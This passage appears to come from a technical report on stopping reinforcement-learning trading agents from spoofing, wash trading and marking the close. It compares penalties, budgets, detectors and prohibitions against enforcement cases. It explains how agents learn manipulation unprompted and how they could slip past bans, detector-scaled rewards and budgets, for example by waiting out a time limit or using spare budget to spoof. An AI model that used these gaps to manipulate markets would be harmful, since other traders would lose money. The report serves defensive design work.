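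Raising $\alpha$ enough will prevent manipulation, and García Arenas gives a formula for a value that is guaranteed to be high enough. For Apple at half-second steps, that value is at least 12 times the spread. But García Arenas notes that $\alpha$ has to be several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread, or the market maker will not be willing to quote. Manipulation probably stops well below the guaranteed value, but the designer would have to solve the model for each stock to find out where.

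### Adding a cancellation charge to the model

A charge per cancelled order would make decoys and ordinary orders less attractive by nearly the same amount, so it would have little effect on the choice between them. The market maker always cancels most of a large decoy order, so it always incurs the charge. But it also incurs the charge on a small ordinary order whenever that order fails to trade, which in Apple shares happens more than 90 per cent of the time in a balanced book at half-second steps.

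A charge per share does distinguish them, but its effect depends on how many shares it takes to unbalance the book. With queues of average length, an extra buy order of about 125 shares would make a balanced Microsoft book buy-heavy, compared with about 620 shares for Apple and 3,700 for Intel. At half a cent per share, the decoy would cost 62 cents in Microsoft and $18.50 in Intel, so the designer would need a different rate for each stock.

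The charge also has to cover all of a firm's agents together. In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) let two market makers learn in the same market for Amazon shares. When both started with the same surplus inventory and traded at half-second steps, one averaged 15 manipulative sequences in 50 steps and the other about one. They avoided posting large orders that would offset each other, and one could benefit from the order-book imbalance the other created. A charge on each agent's own cancellations would miss the agent that benefited from the other's decoys.

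### Changing the rules of the market

An exchange or a government could tax cancellations for everyone. The tax would also deter spoofers whose developers had put no penalty in the reward, but market makers would have to pay it in real money. At 0.4 cents per cancelled share, the market maker that trades 5 of its 100 orders would have to earn 7.6 cents on each share traded, instead of half a cent, to cover the tax. Its spread would have to widen from one cent to about 15. Orders that far from the market would also trade less often, so the market maker might stop quoting.

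Wang and colleagues propose instead that the exchange hide a fixed number of the best price levels on both sides of the order book. This makes it harder for a spoofer to place misleading orders, and the aim is to hide few enough levels that other traders still have useful information. In their simulations, traders who learned from the book made prices more accurate and trading more beneficial overall, but they also made the market vulnerable to spoofing. Hiding prices helped under some market conditions. Wang and colleagues also tested spoofers that sent orders to discover the hidden prices, and found that the effort and risk outweighed the gains.

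The developer of a single agent can't change what an exchange displays, but can examine the sequence in which the agent buys, posts, sells and cancels. None of these charges depends on that sequence.

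## Banning known patterns and training a detector from cases

Regulators often publish the sequence of orders behind a case, sometimes timed to the millisecond. A designer can ban the agent from placing that sequence. With enough examples, the designer can also train a detector that scores how closely a sequence of orders resembles known manipulation, and make the score part of the agent's reward.

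### Turning enforcement cases into bans

Between 2008 and 2016, traders at JPMorgan placed hundreds of thousands of orders in metals and US Treasury futures that they intended to cancel. The CFTC (2020) ordered the bank to pay 920.2 million dollars, the largest sum the agency had ever imposed. The CFTC's *In the Matter of JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2020) describes the usual pattern. A trader placed a fairly small order that he wanted to fill and larger orders on the other side of the market. Once the small order had traded, he cancelled the large ones. Four of the examples are:

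| Contract | Order the trader wanted to fill | Orders on the other side | Time from first large order to first cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bonds, July 2009 | Sell 100 | Buy 1,800 in six orders | 4.9 seconds |
| Treasury notes, September 2011 | Buy 50 | Sell 3,000 in one order | 0.3 seconds |
| Silver, December 2013 | Sell 20, with 5 visible | Buy 100 in one order | 0.8 seconds |
| Long Treasury bonds, June 2015 | Buy 200, with 1 visible | Sell 100 in one order | 2.5 seconds |

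To write this as a condition, let $g$ be the visible size of the small order and $V$ the total size of the large ones. The agent posts the first large order at time $t_p$, the small order starts to trade at $t_f$, and the agent starts cancelling at $t_c$. The ban covers any sequence with

$$V \geq \rho g, \qquad t_p < t_f < t_c, \qquad t_c - t_p \leq \tau.$$

With $\rho = 5$ and $\tau = 5$ seconds, the condition covers all four examples. It has to use the visible size of the order on the other side, because the June 2015 decoy was only half as large as that whole order. In the worked example, the agent sells with a market order, which has no visible size, so the designer would use the full 1,000 shares. The decoys are ten times as large, and the ban applies if the agent cancels them within five seconds.

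An agent that waits six seconds escapes the ban. A longer limit would cover that case, but it would also cover a larger number of honest traders who changed their minds.

The designer also has to decide which action to block, because the sequence is not complete until the agent cancels. Blocking the sale while the decoys are in the book would rule out market making. Blocking the cancellation until the five seconds are over imposes a minimum resting time, which also prevents honest traders from withdrawing their orders when bad news arrives.

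Wash trading is much easier to ban. Mondo Visione's *CFTC Sanctions Trading Firm $212,500 For Wash Sales* (2025) reports that Shinhan Securities paid $212,500 in September 2025 because its trader had entered nearly simultaneous buy and sell orders, for equal quantities of one futures contract, in accounts with the same beneficial owner. A designer can forbid the agent to send any order that would trade against an order from an account with the same owner. An honest agent loses almost nothing under this rule, since such a trade leaves the owner with the same position and a fee to pay.

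The ban should cover trades whose quantities are similar but not equal, as in a case reported in Mondaq's *Commodity Trading Firm Settles CFTC Charges for Engaging in Wash Sales* (2020). It should also cover all of a firm's programs together. FindKnowDo's *Digital Asset Company Settles CFTC Reporting and Wash Trade Violations* describes a company whose two trading programs matched orders with each other on its own platform. The CFTC found that the company had recklessly reported the prices and volumes of those trades, while a former employee had done the wash trading. Trades between a firm's own programs can therefore lead to charges other than wash trading.

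The SEC (2014) case against Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm, gives a clear pattern for marking the close. Nasdaq ends each day with an auction, at a price close to the last price in ordinary trading. When the auction had too few sellers, Athena placed an order to sell in it, then bought the same shares in ordinary trading during the last two seconds. Suppose a firm buys 10,000 shares this way while the price rises steadily from 100.00 to 100.06, and sells them in the auction at 100.06. It pays 100.03 on average, so it makes 300 dollars.

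In the seconds before the close, Athena accounted for more than 70 per cent of Nasdaq trading in the affected shares. A designer could therefore cap the agent's share of trading in the final seconds whenever it has an auction order on the other side. The right cap is hard to set. According to Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014), the SEC found that Athena kept its orders large enough to move the price but small enough to avoid regulators' attention. A learning agent would probably trade right up to the cap, which might still move the price of a thinly traded share.

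The SEC also had emails, including one in which an Athena manager told colleagues to "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size". Gravy was the name of the algorithm. A trained agent doesn't write such emails, so a ban based on the trading pattern leaves out some of the evidence that supported the SEC's case.

All these firms settled, so the patterns above come from regulators' findings rather than trials of the firms, though a federal jury in Chicago convicted two of the JPMorgan traders, Michael Nowak and Gregg Smith, of spoofing in 2022. A list of such cases includes only conduct that regulators noticed and chose to pursue.

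### Why the European indicators are not definitions

Annex I of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation lists seven indicators of false signals and abnormal prices. Three of them are close to the cases above:

| Case | Feature used in the ban | Nearest indicator in Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Large orders that the trader cancels after a trade on the other side | Orders that change the best prices or the visible book, and that the trader removes before they execute |
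| Shinhan | Same owner on both sides | Transactions that do not change beneficial ownership |
| Athena | Share of trading in the final seconds | Trading around the time of a reference price that changes that price |

The other four concern trading that is large compared with the day's volume, price changes caused by someone who already has a large position, quick reversals of position, and short bursts of trading after which the price returns to where it was.

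A program could calculate all of these, but the regulation gives no thresholds. Most of the indicators refer to "the extent to which" something happens. Authorities have to take them into account when they examine trades, but under the regulation they "shall not necessarily be deemed, in themselves, to constitute market manipulation". A market maker routinely changes the best bid and removes unfilled orders, so it would meet the indicator for spoofing almost constantly. The list is not exhaustive, so conduct that meets none of the indicators may still be manipulation.

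*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) adds more specific descriptions. In layering and spoofing, a trader submits multiple or large orders on one side of the book, often away from the best price, to trade on the other side, and then removes them. One sign of marking the close is a large order entered a few minutes before an auction sets its price and canceled seconds before the book freezes.

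These descriptions are narrower than the indicators mostly because they mention the trader's purpose. Spoofers place their orders "in order to execute a trade", and traders mark the close "in an effort to" move the reference price. Without those words, the descriptions would cover a lot of lawful trading. A designer could instead use the indicators as inputs to a detector, which can weigh them together.

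### How Byrd trained a detector

Training a detector requires sequences of orders labeled to show which were manipulative. Public market data are anonymous, so an outsider can't tell which orders came from the same trader. Byrd mentions a study that used data from Chinese regulators after enforcement actions, but the study identified only the days on which spoofing took place, and a reward term has to distinguish one sale from the next.

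Byrd therefore generated labelled data in a simulated market. The market contained 500 traders that bid and offered at random around a private valuation, 500 that traded when the price differed from their valuation, and 10 fast traders that predicted price changes from the order book. Byrd added a hand-written spoofer that bought shares, posted buy orders just below the best bid, moved them as the price changed so that they would not trade, then sold its shares and cancelled the orders. The simulation covered 1,160 days, and the spoofer ran in an honest mode on 200 of them. Spoofing was profitable, and the losses fell on the 10 fast traders.

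Byrd then cut each trader's messages into sequences of 20, which produced 2,611,707 sequences. The spoofer sent 84,666 of them, about 3.2 per cent. Each message had four features: its type (order or cancellation), its side (buy or sell), its price relative to the best price, and its quantity. Type and side were enough to identify nearly all the spoofing sequences, while price alone was useless.

The final detector used only those two features. It was a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns in neighbouring messages. In a test on about 522,000 unseen sequences, it wrongly flagged 36 honest ones and missed one of about 17,000 from the spoofer.

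That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the training and test spoofing sequences came from the same spoofer. Byrd's list of simulated traders also includes no market maker that keeps orders on both sides of the book. The detector ignores order size, the most obvious feature in the JPMorgan examples, so a trader who often cancels very small buy orders might get a high score.

The detector recognised some spoofing that was not in its training data. Byrd wrote a second spoofing policy using the actions that would be available to the learning agents, and the detector gave it an average score of 0.842 on a scale from zero to one. An honest policy built from the same actions scored 0.000.

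### Training agents with the detector's score

The state that Byrd's learning agents observed contained a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent held shares, whether it had unfilled orders and whether selling would reach its profit target. The reward was the dollar gain or loss on each sale, minus a small cost for each message. The agents picked actions at random, with better odds for actions that had a higher Q-value:

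$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,j)}}.$$

The restricted agent could only buy at the market price, sell its shares or wait, so it had no way to post decoys. The unconstrained agent could also post buy orders below the best bid, cancel them, or refresh them near the current price. Nobody told it to spoof, but refreshing orders is a large part of the hand-written strategy, so the agent had much less to discover than one that has to choose every message separately.

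The guided agents had the same actions as the unconstrained one. Let $\Theta$ be the detector's score for the agent's last 20 messages. One version reduced the reward for each profitable sale:

$$r' = r\,(1 - \Theta).$$

The other version left the reward alone and changed the odds of each action. For every possible action $a$, the program added the action to the recent history and calculated the score $\Theta_a$ that would result. The agent then chose with probabilities

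$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)(1 - \Theta_a)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,j)(1 - \Theta_j)}}.$$

Each agent trained for 10 simulated days and then traded for another 10, and Byrd repeated this 10 times. The table shows the average daily results in dollars for the agents and the two hand-written policies.

| Agent | Detector score | Profit | Result for the traders that read the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
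| Spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Guided by reduced reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Guided by changed odds | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Both forms of guidance reduced the detector's score by about 90 per cent or more, and the agents earned about a third of the unconstrained learner's profit. That fraction depends on the unconstrained learner's order size, since it made 61,764 dollars with buy orders of 2,500 shares but 120,997 dollars with orders of 1,500. The detector's score for the unconstrained learner, 0.755, is an average over all the order sizes Byrd tried.

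The unconstrained learner also suffered occasional catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks happened when its decoy orders were accidentally filled. The guided agents had no such losses.

Byrd used the same detector to guide the agents and to evaluate them, and defined spoofing as a high score from that detector. The low scores are good evidence that the agents avoided the pattern in the detector's training data, but some of their remaining profit may come from manipulation that the detector does not recognise.

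### When a detected spoof is still the best choice

Multiplying the reward by $1-\Theta$ can reduce the profit from a spoof to zero but can't turn it into a loss. In the version of the worked example where the decoys cost 2 dollars in accidental fills and fees, those costs are charged separately, so the detector does not reduce them.

| Detector score at the sale | Post decoys, then sell | Sell at once | Never buy the shares |
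|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +38 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.755 | +7.80 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −10 | 0 |

If the agent does not yet hold the shares, it stays out of the market when the score is above 0.95. Once it holds them, it spoofs even at the maximum score, because losing 2 dollars is better than losing 10. Byrd's formula probably worked as well as it did because agents in that market could usually make money by trading honestly.

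Subtracting a multiple of the score would solve this problem. At a score of 0.755, the agent would sell at once if the designer subtracted more than about $64 times the score.

Changing the odds of each action has the same weakness. Suppose the designer scales rewards so that 10 dollars equal one unit of Q. For an agent that holds the shares, posting the decoys has a Q-value of 3.8 and selling at once has a Q-value of −1. If these are its only two options, it posts the decoys 99 per cent of the time without a detector. With a detector that scores the decoys 1 and selling at once 0, it still posts them 73 per cent of the time. If selling at once earned 10 dollars instead of losing 10, the detector would reduce how often the agent posts the decoys from 94 to 27 per cent of the time.

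When a suspicious action has a negative Q-value, the formula can make the agent more likely to choose it, because a high score moves that value towards zero. To ban suspicious actions outright, the designer would have to remove every action whose score is above some threshold. False alarms would then block honest actions completely.

The agent also has trouble learning which of its actions caused the lower reward. None of them is wrong by itself, and the score depends on the last 20 messages, most of which the agent's state leaves out. The same sale in the same state can earn the full reward one time and almost nothing another, and Q-learning averages the two. Adding the message history to the state would fix this, but the agent would have far more states to learn about.

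Timing also makes detection harder. The agent receives its reward when it sells, before it cancels the decoy orders that helped it, so the detector has to recognise the scheme from the orders posted so far and from earlier cancellations.

### Why potential-based shaping cannot prohibit anything

Byrd's approach builds on work by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who introduced potential-based shaping in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, to help agents learn faster. They add the change in a potential $\Phi$, which can be any function of the state:

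$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the next one. Over a whole episode, the potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount. If the potential is zero at the end, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy begins in that state, so the shaping changes all their totals by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

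Suppose a designer sets the potential at −50 while the agent's recent messages look like spoofing, and at zero otherwise. The agent loses 50 dollars of reward when it posts its decoys. It gets the 50 dollars back when those messages leave the recent history, or when the episode ends. With $\gamma$ close to one, spoofing is still worth 38 dollars and selling immediately still loses 10.

A prohibition can't take this form, because it has to make the agent choose a different policy whenever the most profitable one is illegal. Byrd's multiplied reward doesn't take this form, so it could change what the agents did.

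### A detector that needs no labelled cases

Fabre and Challet point out that some researchers train detectors on prosecuted cases. Such detectors are limited by what regulators have already caught. Fabre and Challet's own calculation of a spoofer's expected gain needs no labeled cases and is fast enough to run while the market is open. A designer could subtract that expected gain from the agent's reward.

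Based on their results, Fabre and Challet call spoofing detectors inadequate if they leave out an order's distance from the best price. In Byrd's simulation, however, price did not help identify which messages came from the spoofer. Fabre and Challet measured an order's effect on the price, which is closer to what a designer wants to penalise.

Many ordinary large orders would again incur the penalty. A designer could reduce false alarms by penalizing the agent only if it also trades on the other side of the book within a few seconds. An investor who posts a large buy order and never sells would then avoid the penalty, while the agent in the worked example would be penalized for its decoys as soon as it sold. The penalty would still fall on market makers, which trade on both sides all day.

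## Choosing between a penalty weight, a budget and a prohibition

The designer can measure artificial profit, cancelled shares or a detector's score as a number $m$. During training, the designer can then penalize the agent for each unit of $m$, limit the average $m$, or forbid it altogether.

Suppose the agent in the worked example can either spoof once a day and earn 40 dollars, or trade honestly and earn 4. Let $m$ be 1 on a day with spoofing and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of $\lambda m$, a day of spoofing is worth $40-\lambda$, so spoofing is the best policy if $\lambda$ is below 36 and honest trading is the best policy if it is above 36. Raising the weight from 5 to 35 lowers the agent's reward, but the agent still spoofs.

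### How a budget works

A manipulation budget $d$ limits the average amount of measured manipulation. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to work by Altman in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The constrained version adds a cost, which here is $m$, and asks for

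$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_m(\pi) \leq d,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward under the policy $\pi$ and $J_m(\pi)$ is the expected total cost. The example uses daily averages instead of totals. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy is to spoof on one day in ten, which earns $0.1 \times 40 + 0.9 \times 4 = 7.6$ dollars a day.

Training usually works with the Lagrangian form of the problem:

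$$\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_m(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ does the same job as a penalty weight, but the training procedure sets it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes it as the "price" of breaking the constraint. The agent learns from the reward $r - \lambda m$, and after each round of training the program updates the multiplier:

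$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_m(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multiplier changes. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so that the agent has time to respond to each new value.

With $\eta = 1$ and a starting multiplier of zero, the agent in the example spoofs every day at first, and the multiplier rises by 0.9 per update. It reaches 36 after 40 updates. The agent then trades honestly, so the multiplier falls by 0.1 per update until spoofing again earns more reward than honest trading after the penalty. From then on, the agent spoofs in about one update out of ten. Its average spoofing rate matches the budget, but at each update its policy is either to spoof every day or never to spoof. Which policy the saved agent follows depends on when the developer stops training.

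Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, found a similar instability in a small mathematical problem and removed it by damping the updates. They also compared fixed weights with adjusted multipliers on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried hit the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried for adjusting the multiplier did. If a designer wants a particular average, adjusting the multiplier is much easier than guessing the weight.

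### A quota for illegal conduct

A budget of 0.1 allows about 25 days of spoofing in a year of 250 trading days. The law has no such allowance, since a single episode can be an offence. The budget is also a written record of how much spoofing the developer was prepared to accept.

A penalty weight can hide the same decision. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit is a claim others can check, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. In the example, a weight of 35 permits spoofing every day, which nobody could tell from the number alone.

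Budgets make more sense for things that honest traders also do, such as cancelling orders. A cap on the order-to-trade ratio is one such budget. A designer might also want a budget to absorb false alarms, but the agent can use any unused part of it for real spoofing. Suppose the measure wrongly flags honest trading on 5 per cent of days, so the designer sets $d$ at 0.05. If the agent finds an honest style that earns 3.90 dollars a day and sets off false alarms on only 2 per cent of days, it can spoof on about 3 per cent of days and earn about 5 dollars a day on average.

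### Setting the budget to zero

Because $m$ is never negative, an average of zero means the agent must never do anything the measure counts as manipulation. In the example, the agent then earns 4 dollars a day, and any fixed weight above 36 gives the same result. The threshold of 36 is the constraint's shadow price, the reward the agent gives up for each unit of manipulation it avoids.

A fixed weight can fail because the shadow price changes. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compared penalty weights with a hard constraint in simulated buildings, where a controller had to keep rooms comfortable while saving energy and carbon. On 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight did 0.2 per cent better than the constraint. On 48 unseen buildings, the same weight did 3.9 per cent worse, because keeping rooms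 comfortable took more energy or carbon in some of them. The gain from spoofing also varies. A weight of 50 would stop the agent in the example, but not on a day when it could gain 150 dollars by selling 3,000 shares at the higher price.

False alarms limit how far the designer can raise the weight. If the measure flags honest trading on 5 per cent of days, a weight above 80 costs the honest agent more on average than the 4 dollars it earns, and it stops trading. If the measure catches 60 per cent of spoofing days, the weight has to be above about 65 to make honest trading pay better than spoofing, so the usable range is about 65 to 80. If it catches half or fewer, no weight can both stop the spoofing and keep the agent in the market.

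An adjusted multiplier has the same problem. When the budget $d$ is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because measured manipulation is never below the budget. Each false alarm raises it until the agent stops trading. Chen and colleagues set their limit slightly above zero and saw a milder version of this. Their multiplier started at 1 and was still rising when training ended, at 50 in one run and 61 in the other. *RLVP* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which agents trained on a penalty but no outcome reward never succeeded at their task.

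Setting the budget to zero also does not prevent violations during training. According to *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), the Lagrangian method turns a hard constraint into a soft one, and the agent usually breaks it at the start. Chen and colleagues compared projection with two penalty methods. Projection replaces each action with the nearest one that a model predicts will meet the requirement. The table gives their results in thousandths per time step, and lower is better. The total includes energy and carbon as well as discomfort.

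| Method | Discomfort after 50,000 steps | Discomfort after 3 million steps | Total after 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 21.9 | 21.2 | 47.1 |
| Adjusted multiplier | 21.3 | 1.6 | 28.0 |
| Projection | 0.14 | 0.13 | 57.2 |

Early in training, both penalty methods caused about 150 times as much discomfort as projection. Projection met the requirement throughout, but its energy and carbon costs grew later, and Chen and colleagues don't know why. The late results come from only two runs per method, and heating a building is very different from trading. Still, a trading agent that learned on a real exchange with an adjusted multiplier would probably send illegal orders before the multiplier was high enough to stop it. The developer should therefore train the agent in a simulator and switch off learning before it trades live.

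Testing can also miss rare violations. A policy that spoofs on one day in a thousand has an 82 per cent chance of not spoofing at all in 200 simulated days. The developer would need about 3,000 simulated days without spoofing to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, and that result would hold only for the simulator. A zero budget does not restrict manipulation that the measure misses.

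### How a spoofer responds to a rising fine

Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang calculated the best strategy for an investor who has 300 seconds to sell 30 shares of Intel. The investor can sell with market orders or limit orders, and can post decoy buy orders at the best bid to make the book buy-heavy. The investor maximises

$$\text{proceeds} - \text{inventory penalty} - \phi \times \text{seconds spent spoofing},$$

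where $\phi$ stands for the expected fine per second. They estimated the market's behaviour from Nasdaq data for October 2017 and simulated each strategy 10,000 times. The averages were:

| Fine per second, in dollars | Shares sold with market orders | Shares bought through decoys | Extra profit over honest selling, before the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.3 | 9.6 | 12.13 |
| 0.027 | 18.8 | 4.5 | 7.07 |
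| 0.04 | 24.1 | 0 | 0 |

With a fine of 0.04 dollars a second, spoofing for the full 300 seconds would cost the investor 12 dollars, almost exactly the extra profit available without a fine. At two thirds of that rate, the investor still made more than half of the extra profit. In a related simulation without a fine, spoofing left the price 52 cents higher on average after five minutes.

Spoofing fell gradually here, unlike in the example with 40 and 4 dollars, because the investor could choose when to spoof. Even at a fine of 0.0045, the investor did not spoof when only a few shares were left to sell. A penalty that is too low therefore removes the least profitable spoofing first and leaves the most profitable. The exact figures depend on the strong assumption that other traders always believe the order book.

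Martínez-Miranda and colleagues used a much simpler model. Their trader moves around a small grid in which each square is a level of portfolio growth and each move is a purchase or sale. One square is blocked because too few contracts are on offer, and a manipulative order moves the block out of the way. Spoofing was among the best actions in most squares when every trade carried a penalty of 1, but only honest actions were optimal when the penalty for manipulative actions was 4.53.

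The threshold makes sense if the trader receives a reward of 1 at every step after reaching the target. With their discount factor of 0.95, the target is then worth 20. From one square, the honest route takes four moves and the manipulative route takes two. If the manipulative move costs $c$, the two routes are worth

$$0.95^4 \times 20 - (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + 0.95^3) = 12.58$$

and

$$0.95^2 \times 20 - 0.95 - c = 17.10 - c.$$

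Manipulation becomes unprofitable when $c$ is above 4.52, which is just below the cost they used. If the target were worth 40, the threshold would be 6.28. A fine that deters manipulation for one profit opportunity may therefore be too small for another.

They also tried making manipulation unreliable, and spoofing remained optimal in some squares even when it had only a 10 per cent chance of moving the block. But an honest trade would also have worked in most of those squares, so this is fairly weak evidence that fines deter better than uncertainty. They found a similar cost threshold, 4.91, for pinging, in which a trader sends orders and cancels them almost instantly to find hidden orders.

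Both of these early models include spoofing as a ready-made action. The later model by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas does not, and it also has no fine. Fabre and Challet describe a study that tried to detect spoofing by working out the spoofer's best strategy and looking for orders that matched it, but they object that real spoofers may not place their orders optimally. Byrd put a detector's score into the reward. In 2026, Tsaknaki and colleagues still list explicit constraints against manipulation as future work, so the best comparison of penalties and constraints in this report comes from heating control.

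### A price or a prohibition

The investor who weighs profit against an expected fine comes from deterrence theory, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968. In this theory, a person commits an offence if the gain is larger than the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If regulators caught one spoofing scheme in 20, the fine would have to exceed 1,000 dollars to deter an agent that gains 50 dollars from each. In training, the designer can penalize the agent every time the measure detects spoofing, so a much smaller penalty may be enough.

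The best argument for a penalty weight is that some conduct is harmful on average but sometimes worthwhile. An investor who urgently needs cash may have good reason to make a large sale that moves the price, and a market maker has good reason to cancel its orders after bad news. A penalty discourages both without ruling them out. It also does less damage than a prohibition when the measure of manipulation is wrong, because an honest agent loses some reward to an occasional false alarm but can carry on trading.

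A penalty weight lets an agent spoof when the expected gain is large enough, but no spoofing is worth allowing, because its profit comes from misleading other traders. Paying a fine also does not make spoofing lawful. A designer who set the penalty equal to the firm's expected fine would train the agent to spoof wherever enforcement is weak.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, and accept penalties for preferences and for rough measures with no clear threshold. Spoofing fits both descriptions, because the law forbids it outright but the available measures of it are rough. The sensible compromise is to prohibit whatever the designer can define precisely, such as trades between accounts with the same owner, and penalize the rest. The penalties should far exceed what the agent could gain, and the designer should still treat any remaining spoofing as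 a failure.

### Blocking single actions and blocking sequences

A filter between the agent and the exchange can enforce a prohibition by checking each order before it goes out. Whether this works depends on what information the check requires.

| Breach | What the filter needs to know | Can it block one action? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade between accounts with the same owner | The owner's other orders in the book | Yes, the order that would trade |
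| Dominating trade just before the close | The agent's share of recent volume | Yes, once the designer has chosen a cap |
| Spoofing or layering | Orders, trades and cancellations over several seconds | Only by blocking some honest orders too |
| Pump and dump | Purchases, sales and other traders' reactions, perhaps over days | Rarely, because each trade can look ordinary |

The designer can make sequences of actions easier to control by adding a record of past conduct to the agent's state. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that keeps a running total of the cost and penalizes the agent for the whole total at the step where it exceeds the limit. If the measure counts a spoof only when the agent cancels its decoy orders, the penalty comes after the profitable sale, and the agent has to learn that its mistake was posting the decoys several steps earlier.

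A filter can also leave the agent with no permitted action. An honest agent might have buy orders open when bad news leads it to sell. Cancelling those orders would complete the banned sequence, but leaving them open could make it buy more shares in a falling market. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when no setting could keep a room comfortable, and their hard-constrained controller chose the smallest possible violation. A trading filter could let the agent cancel, then block further large orders until a person has reviewed the episode.

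## Exempting market making, hedging and other lawful trading

Every measure described so far also penalises some lawful trading. Fox and colleagues would ban a trading strategy only if the benefits of reducing it outweighed the harm, and they count as harm the loss of useful trades that a ban deters because they resemble the banned strategy. A designer can reduce that harm by exempting honest traders. But each exemption depends on a fact that distinguishes the honest trader from a manipulator, and the agent's order log often doesn't contain it.

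| Measure | Lawful trading it penalises | Fact that would clear the trader | Where to find that fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation charge or minimum resting time | A market maker withdraws its orders after news | The news came after the orders and made them unattractive | A news feed, if the agent stores it with accurate times |
| Ban on a spoofing pattern, or a detector's score | A market maker replaces its buy orders after a sale | It would have been glad to buy | The agent's own estimates of value |
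| Impact charge or cap on trading near the close | A hedger trades heavily at the close | Its other contracts settle at the closing price | The firm's records of contracts and clients |
| Price distortion, compared with a market without the agent's orders | A fund buys while the price is rising | It would buy as much if its orders did not move the price | A simulation, or the fund's research and client instructions |

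### What the records can show

Suppose a market maker has a sell order for 1,000 shares at 100.00 and buy orders for 5,000 shares at several lower prices. When the sell order trades, the market maker expects the price to rise, so it cancels the buy orders and posts new ones a cent higher. The ban based on the JPMorgan cases covers this sequence, because a small order traded and larger orders on the other side disappeared within seconds. The market maker is innocent if it was willing to buy the 5,000 shares. García Arenas separated the two motives for a large order by comparing the reward the agent expected if the order traded with the reward it expected if it didn't. The designer can make the same comparison for the buy orders, but a supervisor who has only the order log can't.

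Cancellations after bad news are easier to explain if the agent records the news. The designer could exempt any cancellation made within a second after a relevant news item. However, companies and statistical offices announce many publication times in advance, so an agent could post decoy orders just before one, sell its shares, and cancel the decoys when the figures appear. The exemption should therefore exclude scheduled announcements, although honest market makers also withdraw orders around them.

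An order log can make a hedger with no reason to move the price look more suspicious than one who has a reason. Suppose a bank promises to sell a client 100,000 shares at today's closing price. If the bank buys all 100,000 in the closing auction, it pays the same price that it receives, so it gains nothing by pushing the price up. Suppose instead that it buys 80,000 shares earlier in the day and only 20,000 in the auction. If its auction purchases raise the closing price by 10 cents, the client pays 10,000 dollars more and those purchases cost the bank 2,000 dollars more, so the bank gains 8,000 dollars. A cap on trading at the close would penalise the bank far more heavily in the first case, even though it has a reason to move the price only in the second.

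Let $h$ be the number of shares on which the firm will receive the closing price and $q$ the number it buys at that price. A rise of $x$ dollars in the closing price then brings the firm

$$(h - q)\,x.$$

The agent has access to $q$, but it has access to $h$ only if it is connected to the records of the firm's other contracts. A designer who leaves $h$ out will also misjudge a growing share of ordinary trading. Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable* reports that closing auctions and other mechanisms gained business from continuous trading on European exchanges between 2022 and 2025.

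A fund that buys into a rising price might be investing new contributions, following a trend or acting on research. Its orders can look just like the first stage of a pump and dump, and the difference may not appear until the agent sells, perhaps weeks later. An agent trained only on recorded prices is unlikely to have learned to pump and dump. For any other agent, the developer can run the removal test to see whether the agent still buys.

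### Why most alarms are false

Manipulation is rare compared with ordinary trading, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 order sequences is abusive, and a detector flags 99 per cent of abusive sequences (its sensitivity) and passes 99 per cent of honest ones (its specificity). Out of a million sequences, 100 are abusive and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest sequences, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 per cent, are correct.

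In general, if $b$ is the proportion of abusive sequences, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the proportion of correct alarms is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}.$$

In this example, the specificity would have to be about 99.99 per cent for half the alarms to be correct. Byrd's detector did slightly better, with about one false alarm for every 14,000 honest sequences. Nearly all its alarms in the test were correct because about 3 per cent of the sequences came from the spoofer. If only one sequence in 10,000 were abusive, about 58 per cent of its alarms would be correct, assuming that real honest traders resembled the simulated ones.

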